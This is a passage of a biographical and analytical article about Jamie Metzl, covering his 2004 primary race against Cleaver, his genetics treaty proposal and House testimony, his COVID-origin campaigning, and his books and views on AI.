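KCUR, the local public radio station, said the two candidates had very similar policies but were themselves as different as could be. Metzl campaigned as an expert, posting detailed position papers on his website and bringing Clarke to Kansas City to endorse him. He also seemed to turn up at every event in town. Scott Burnett, a county legislator who supported Cleaver, granted that "policy wonks" liked Metzl's plans, but said that most people knew Cleaver as someone who could bring groups together.

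The contrast between Metzl and Cleaver showed in a debate on 22 June 2004. The Pitch's *The Preach and the Prep*, an opinionated account in a Kansas City weekly, reports that Metzl cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which widened the government's power to obtain private records. Cleaver replied more broadly that he would not give up one freedom for security. When Metzl said that only he had specific plans, Cleaver named four towns in the district, said they were his website and added, "I know the people who live there."

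By then the campaign was mostly about Cleaver's car wash in the suburb of Grandview. Around late May, Metzl had begun running radio advertisements about its back taxes. The Kansas City Star then reported that the loan Cleaver had used to buy the business appeared to stretch the legal limits. It also reported that until recently he had not carried the workers' compensation insurance that Missouri law required. Metzl's staff had been offering the insurance documents to journalists for weeks before the story appeared on the morning of the debate. That evening Metzl asked why someone who would "operate around the law in Kansas City" should behave any better in Washington, and Cleaver's supporters booed.

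Cleaver's main reply was about Metzl's conduct. The day before the debate, he had spoken of the "politics of personal destruction" and said he did not call the news media every day. On the insurance, he told The Pitch that his employees "are covered from injury at the car wash now, and they have been", but did not explain how. He added that Metzl did not understand because he had not lived in the city. He told Roll Call that voters never asked him about the insurance.

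The Pitch found Metzl's tactics possibly unseemly but the questions legitimate, which seems fair. The charges concerned a candidate's taxes, a loan from a redevelopment programme and his duties as an employer, all of which bear on fitness for office. Making them was also risky for a newcomer who still had to introduce himself to voters.

### The result

On 3 August Cleaver won by 72,530 votes to 48,531, or 59.9% to 40.1%. He went on to win the seat in November.

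Roll Call's *Candidates Await Final Counts in Missouri, Kansas Primaries*, published the next day, attributed the result to Cleaver's name recognition and the backing of the Black Caucus, which had outweighed Metzl's larger spending. The reporter thought the race had been much harder fought than the margin suggested. A later Roll Call article, *A Surprising Race in Kansas City*, added that voters "seemed to revolt against the charges" because they hardly knew the person making them.

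The local figures support the first explanation. Cleaver beat Metzl by nearly 26,000 votes in Kansas City, more than his overall margin of victory. Cleaver lost the rest of Jackson County, which includes Independence, by about 180 votes, and also lost the small part of Cass County in the district. Metzl therefore roughly tied Cleaver in the suburbs, where he needed to win by a large margin.

The evidence for a revolt is weaker, since it is a reporter's impression and not a survey of voters. It is consistent with the result, though. In June Burnett, a Cleaver supporter, had predicted that Cleaver would win by 55% to 45%, and after six more weeks of attacks Cleaver did better than that. But Cleaver had started far ahead, and Metzl might not have reached 40% by running on position papers alone.

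### Partnership for a Secure America and the Asia Society

After the defeat Metzl returned to policy work, now outside government. Around 2004 or 2005 he founded Partnership for a Secure America with Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, and Rudman, the Republican who had been his chairman on the task force. The group tries to keep foreign policy from dividing entirely along party lines, partly by bringing together congressional staff from both parties. Metzl's website still lists him as co-chair of its board.

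His main job was at the Asia Society. According to the usual biographical account, Richard Holbrooke, the Society's chairman and the diplomat who had negotiated the Dayton Accords, recruited him in 2004 as executive vice president. He stayed for six years, until about 2010. His title is well attested, but the story of his recruitment and the exact dates come from accounts close to Metzl.

The same accounts credit him with helping to establish Asia 21, a programme that brings together younger leaders from across the Asia-Pacific region in the hope that meeting early in their careers will make it easier for them to work together later. The accounts also mention new policy projects and an overhaul of the Society's media work. It is hard to judge how much of this was Metzl's own doing, because many people contribute to a large institution's programmes and its second-in-command can plausibly claim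 a share in most of them.

The Asia Society brought him back to the region he had studied at Oxford, but his interests were already moving elsewhere. In 2008, while working there, he testified to Congress about genetics. According to his Atlantic Council profile, which gives no dates for this work, he also monitored elections in Afghanistan and the Philippines and advised the North Korean government on setting up special economic zones, areas with looser rules meant to attract foreign investment.

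### The Atlantic Council

Metzl's website calls him a senior fellow of the Atlantic Council, but the Council's own title for him is nonresident senior fellow, for technology and national security. A resident fellow is normally on a think tank's staff, while a nonresident fellow has a looser affiliation alongside other work and occasionally writes or comments under the institution's name.

Much of the recent activity the Council lists for Metzl is television appearances. In May 2025 he argued on CNN for vetting student visa applicants carefully, but also for keeping talented foreigners in the country. In June he told several outlets that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had left the United States in a better position.

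### Biden and the Democratic Party

Metzl has not run for office again, but he has become a public critic of his own party. After Biden's poor debate on 27 June 2024, Metzl praised his former boss and asked him to decline the nomination (*Jamie Metzl Statement Following the 6/27/24 Presidential Debate*, 2024). He wanted an open contest to replace Biden and thought Vice President Kamala Harris could not win. In mid-July he started a petition among former Biden staff. It had only a handful of names at first, some apparently fake, but Karl Inderfurth, a former assistant secretary of state, was among the signatories (The Bulwark, *Former Biden Staffers Circulate Petition Calling for Him to Exit Race*). Biden withdrew on 21 July under pressure from far more powerful Democrats, and nothing suggests the petition affected his decision. In 2026 Metzl criticised the party's left, calling the Democratic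 Socialists of America, a left-wing membership organisation, a radical movement trying to take over the party (Fox News, *Lifelong Democrat warns DSA threatens party, country*). He has also defended another petition, which urges Democrats to separate themselves from people he accuses of bigotry and anti-Americanism.

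## From foreign policy to genetics and artificial intelligence

Metzl dates his interest in genetics to the late 1990s, when he worked at the National Security Council. The first public evidence of it is from 2008, when he was at the Asia Society.

Metzl's account of how his interest began has changed slightly. *Seeing the Future*, a profile in Brown's alumni magazine (Bunch, 2017), reports that Richard Clarke urged Metzl to find a problem nobody else was thinking about, and that Metzl "kept coming back to genetics and biotechnology". On The Creative Penn (2025), a podcast for authors, he described the problem as the intersection of genetics, biotechnology and "what we now call AI". No document from the 1990s confirms either version. The earlier one is more plausible because his 2008 publications were almost entirely about genes. He had no training in genetics and has said that he took his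 last biology course in high school.

### "Brave New World War"

The article came out in the spring 2008 issue of Democracy, a progressive policy journal. By 24 March, Reynolds (2008) had responded in *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction*, a blog post for the Center for Genetics and Society. The Californian group opposes heritable genetic enhancement.

In *Brave New World War*, Metzl noted that fertility clinics could already test embryos and implant the healthiest. He expected that doctors would go on to add or change genes in embryos, and that children would pass these changes to their descendants. He thought countries would disagree about whether to allow this, as they already did about genetically modified crops, and that a dispute over people would be far worse.

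Countries would then compete. If China, for example, produced people who could work longer hours and think more inventively, other countries could do nothing and risk falling behind, copy China, or try to make it stop, possibly by force. Metzl thought a "genetic Sputnik moment" of this kind could lead to war. A national ban would not help, because the scientists and their knowledge would move to wherever the rules were looser, so the rules had to be international.

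The argument holds even if enhancement works poorly, as long as governments fear that it works well. But the comparison with an arms race is weakened by the long delay, since a government that edited embryos would wait about twenty years for its first adult soldiers or engineers. Its rivals could use that time to see whether the project was succeeding, though Metzl thought they would be too frightened to wait.

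His remedy was a Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear power. Countries advanced in genetics would share basic science with the rest. In exchange, every member would accept common rules, possibly including bans on cloning people and on making inheritable changes to embryos. Students from member countries might get priority for places on genetics programmes abroad, and members could not give research grants to institutions in countries outside the treaty. A state that tolerated systematic violations might face economic sanctions. A committee of experts and ethicists would report every year, and members would regularly renegotiate the list of abuses.

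He wanted penalties because earlier agreements had none. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, but it was not binding. Britain, China, South Korea and Singapore, which all had ambitions in the life sciences, voted against it.

### The case against the treaty

In the journal's next issue, Stanford law professor Henry Greely replied in *The Genetics of Fear* that Metzl had greatly overestimated the science. He wrote that nearly thirty years of attempts to treat patients by inserting genes had produced almost no successes and several deaths. Traits such as intelligence probably depended on 40 or 50 genes, each with a small effect, and nobody knew what else those genes did. An embryo given ten variants for high intelligence might become a genius who was certain to develop a fatal childhood cancer.

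Greely also doubted that genetic enhancement would give a military advantage, since armies already had binoculars, aircraft and drugs that keep soldiers awake, all cheaper and quicker than breeding better soldiers. The treaty would be very hard to enforce, because countries had managed to hide even nuclear reactors and halls full of centrifuges, and genetic enhancement would need only a small laboratory and a fertility clinic. Policing it could also slow medical research, because treatment and enhancement use the same techniques. Three bioethics experts had already proposed something similar in 2002.

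Greely suspected that opponents of enhancement were drawn to the idea of naturalness. The Center for Genetics and Society rejected this in *All in the Genes* (2008), a letter to the journal, and said it opposed enhancement on grounds of equality, since only some parents could afford to buy advantages for their children.

Greely made the stronger argument. Researchers have since linked thousands of genetic variants to height and to educational attainment, so engineering such traits looks even harder than he thought. Metzl never gave a good answer on how to enforce the treaty, although he had admitted from the start that it would be "incredibly difficult to negotiate".

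### The House hearing

On 19 June 2008 Metzl was the first of four witnesses before a House subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade. Democracy (2008) announced that his article had prompted the hearing. The chairman, Brad Sherman, nearly confirmed this when he thanked Metzl for making the subject relevant to the subcommittee.

Metzl was more cautious in person. In the transcript of *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2008), he called it premature to start drafting a treaty and asked instead for a commission on the security implications of genetics. In his written statement, he warned that private groups might do the work on ships in international waters, a problem the article had barely touched.

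Ed Royce, the senior Republican, pointed out that the nuclear treaty was weakening and asked whether the United States would want an international committee overseeing it. Metzl conceded that genetics has no line as clear as the one between having nuclear weapons and not having them. He said the rules would have to be permissive enough for Britain and Singapore to accept, and forbid only the worst abuses. He called his proposed treaty "only the best approach that I could think of."

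Sherman raised a more precise objection: the nuclear treaty lets a country come within months of building a bomb without breaking the rules. He asked how a genetics treaty would avoid the same loophole. Metzl answered that the treaty should mostly restrict how countries used the science and leave research alone, because "knowledge finds a way". Sherman said he was "a little scared of that", with reason, since the treaty would then allow every step before the last.

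Metzl was more persuasive about embryo testing. Richard Hayes, director of the Center for Genetics and Society, thought there were few grey areas between screening out disease and choosing desirable traits. Metzl replied that the line would be extremely difficult to draw, because everyone carries many mutations and parents would have more to choose from as tests improved. Companies now sell tests that rank embryos by their risk of common diseases, which depend on many genes.

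Sherman brought up artificial intelligence. In his written statement, he described computers helping to build ever more intelligent computers, "a positive feedback loop", and called engineered intelligence potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. Metzl listed information technology among several converging fields in his own written statement, but his warnings were about changes to human genes.

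### Novels, then *Hacking Darwin*

Metzl felt that the articles and testimony were not getting enough attention, so he turned to fiction, as he had once before. He wrote his first novel, *The Depths of the Sea* (2004), because he thought his thesis on Cambodia had missed the human side of the story, and it took nine years to be published.

*Genesis Code* (2014) is a thriller about genetic engineering and rivalry between great powers. In *Eternal Sonata* (2016), set in 2025, a Kansas City Star reporter investigates the murder of a stem-cell researcher who seemed close to reversing ageing. Clarke discussed the second novel with Metzl at its launch in October 2016, which the Atlantic Council announced in *The National Security Implication of the Genetics Revolution*. Both novels share the 2008 article's premise that states will compete to control the science.

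Metzl told The Creative Penn that audiences on his book tours could follow the science when he explained it in his own way. This led him to write *Hacking Darwin* (2019), a non-fiction book for general readers about human genetic engineering. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the book mainly calls for a "species-wide dialogue" on the subject.

In *A book excerpt and interview with Jamie Metzl, author of “Hacking Darwin”*, K.N.C. of The Economist called the book "a thoughtful romp". But Greely's objections to the 2008 article also apply to the book's bolder forecasts. Metzl told New Atlas, a technology site, that "there's nothing we can do to stop the science" and that the question was one of ethics. If the science can't be stopped, it is hard to see how a worldwide conversation would restrain a government or a clinic that had decided to go ahead.

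Metzl also says he "essentially predicted" the first gene-edited babies, including which gene would be edited. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced their birth in November 2018, having altered the gene CCR5 to try to make them resistant to HIV. *Hacking Darwin* was published the following April, so the prediction must have been in a draft or in earlier remarks. CCR5 was a fairly obvious guess, because Chinese researchers had already reported editing it in embryos that could not develop into babies.

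### The World Health Organization committee

He's announcement caused an international outcry, and the World Health Organization (WHO) responded by forming an expert committee on how to govern human genome editing. Metzl was one of its eighteen members. Metzl recalls that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, invited him after *Hacking Darwin* came out. But the committee first met in March 2019, a month before the book was published, so the invitation may well have come first.

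At that first meeting, the members agreed that it would be irresponsible for anyone to go ahead with heritable editing in patients at that time. In their final recommendations, published in July 2021, they asked the WHO to lead internationally and to develop its registry of genome-editing trials. They also called for a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research, and for fairer access to treatments for poorer countries.

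The registry and the reporting system would provide some of the monitoring that Metzl wanted in 2008. But the committee did not propose a treaty, and its recommendations are not binding. All eighteen members share responsibility for the recommendations, and there is no public record of which ones Metzl argued for or wrote.

### The origin of COVID-19

From early 2020 Metzl campaigned for a full inquiry into whether the pandemic began with a research accident in Wuhan. He started a website that April, called for a national commission in August and helped to organise four open letters in 2021. In March 2023 he testified to a House subcommittee at the invitation of its Republican majority. His personal website repeats a description of him as "the original COVID-19 whistleblower", but he was an outside campaigner, and whistleblowers are normally insiders. Many virologists favour a natural origin.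 In 2022 Michael Worobey, Kristian Andersen and colleagues showed that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. A WHO expert group concluded in 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had withheld information. The missing information supports Metzl's demand for an inquiry more than his suspicion of a laboratory.

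Also in 2020 he founded OneShared.World, whose supporters drafted a "Declaration of Interdependence" calling for countries to tackle shared dangers together.

### How AI entered his work

Metzl began writing about AI as a subject of its own around 2015, when he published a short story, "A Visit to Weizenbaum", in an Atlantic Council anthology. The title appears to refer to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s. Metzl published a full book on AI almost a decade later.

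In *Superconvergence* (2024), Metzl treats AI as the technology that speeds up the others. Genetics produces more data than people can interpret unaided, and AI can find patterns in it that suggest new treatments or crops. Most of the book is about benefits. Medicine could fit treatment to each patient's biology and catch diseases earlier, and farms could feed a population approaching ten billion without clearing the remaining wild land. He wants governments, companies and citizens to share the work of limiting the harms.

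A research assistant used an early version of ChatGPT to format the notes for the hardback. Metzl later found that it had invented about half of them, and he said correcting them took ten times as long.

### *The AI Ten Commandments*

His next book lists an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5, as co-author. It grew out of a talk on AI and spirituality he gave in summer 2025 at the Chautauqua Institution, a cultural centre in New York State. He had asked the model to consider all of recorded history and every moral tradition, and to name ten principles that would bring the most peace, happiness and flourishing if everyone followed them.

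The answers include compassion for every being, protecting the vulnerable, truthfulness, generosity, understanding before judging, settling conflicts fairly, living in harmony with nature and respecting others' freedom. Metzl offers them as a complement to the biblical commandments. On the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, he compared the model to a "neutral arbiter", like a machine calling balls and strikes in baseball.

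That comparison is poor because a language model's answers depend on the texts its developers collected and how they trained it to respond. Metzl said in the same interview that social media systems "are not neutral" and have their own values. He also faults the old commandments because hard cases need exceptions, and the principles have the same fault. For example, he argued that Ukraine cannot limit the autonomy of its weapons if Russia does not. The list does not help someone who wants both to do no harm and to protect the vulnerable decide whether Metzl is right.

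He says he planned the book alone and then gave GPT-5 samples of his writing so that it could imitate his style. When he needed a few paragraphs summarising a large field, he supplied the opening sentence and the points to cover, asked for several rounds of changes and edited the result. One such passage was about ant colonies. He estimates that he would have needed a month to read enough of the biologist E. O. Wilson to write it himself. The method saves time on subjects the author has not read up on, where he is also least able to spot mistakes.

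As opinion turned against AI, his description of the work shifted from its speed to the effort it took. In November 2025 he told The Creative Penn that he had a first draft in two days. In 2026 he told The Jordan Harbinger Show that he had cut 40% of the draft, rewritten the rest and hired two editors, and that working alone would have been easier. Both accounts can be true, since the first is mostly about the draft and the second is mostly about what followed.

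Metzl's agent told him that no traditional publisher would both credit GPT-5 on the cover and release the book within months, so he set up his own company. NetGalley, a site for advance reading copies, gives the publication date as 21 April 2026. Metzl had expected readers to admire his openness, but he says many assumed that he had pressed a button and gone swimming. He also reports support from the Vatican and from Angela Buchdahl, a prominent New York rabbi. The evidence for both the hostility and the support is his own account.

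Metzl deserves credit for disclosing his use of AI, which many authors would have kept quiet about. It is less clear that "co-author" is the right word, since GPT-5 cannot own the copyright or be held responsible for errors, and Metzl had the final say over every sentence.

His next book is a novel, *Virtuosa*, about AI and classical music. He discussed the thoughts of its robot pianist with ChatGPT but describes the writing as his own. His website was still taking advance orders on 1 December 2026, and he has said the book will appear in February.

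### His views on AI in 2026

Metzl calls public anxiety about AI "totally justified". He does not want safety to depend on a particular company's conscience, and he applied this view to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its AI without limits on autonomous targeting and on surveillance of Americans. Metzl shared both concerns but thought it would be "insane" for thousands of defence suppliers each to set their own ethical terms. He wanted governments to set common standards, though fairly permissive ones for the battlefield. In 2008 he had reasoned similarly that countries would put themselves at a disadvantage by holding back alone, and he now extended that reasoning to companies. His argument leaves open what a company should do when governments have no adequate rules, as was the case for Anthropic.

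Metzl expects a painful transition for jobs but not permanent mass unemployment. He would rather guarantee services such as health care and retraining than pay everyone a basic income, because he thinks people need the sense of accomplishment that work gives them.

He is least convincing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he dismisses as "BS". He defines it as machines doing most or all cognitive tasks better than the average person, but then argues against the much stronger claim that machines will do everything better than humans, which he calls "preposterous". His reasons are that humans are the product of almost four billion years of evolution and that people still enjoy watching other people play chess. Evolution explains where human abilities came from, but this does not show that machines cannot match them. The chess example is about what people value, and in giving it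 he concedes that machines play better.

AI's recent advances in mathematics are awkward for Metzl, because proving theorems is demanding cognitive work. He acknowledges the speed of change in a post on his website, "What AI's Math Breakthroughs Reveal About Our Future", which opens by warning readers whose minds are already spinning that "the spinning is about to get much faster".

This evidence makes AGI in Metzl's own, weaker sense look far from absurd. It doesn't show that machines can do everything better than humans, though Metzl has always accepted that they would be superhuman in many areas.

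### Business interests

Metzl has money and reputation at stake in the technologies he writes about. In 2021 he helped the investment firm WisdomTree set up its BioRevolution fund, which buys shares in companies that stand to gain from advances in genetics and biotechnology, and he remains its "special strategist". He is paid to speak to companies and has advised Walmart and several biotechnology start-ups, according to the Brunswick Group, a corporate advisory firm.

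The most relevant of these roles is his seat on the advisory board of Genomic Prediction, which sells genetic tests for embryos, including estimates of their risk of common diseases. Metzl told Congress that nobody could easily draw a line in this area. He lists his roles openly, and his calls for regulation do not obviously serve them. But he has suggested that many people who promote AGI are "a bit self-interested", and readers can fairly apply the same caution to his optimism about biotechnology.
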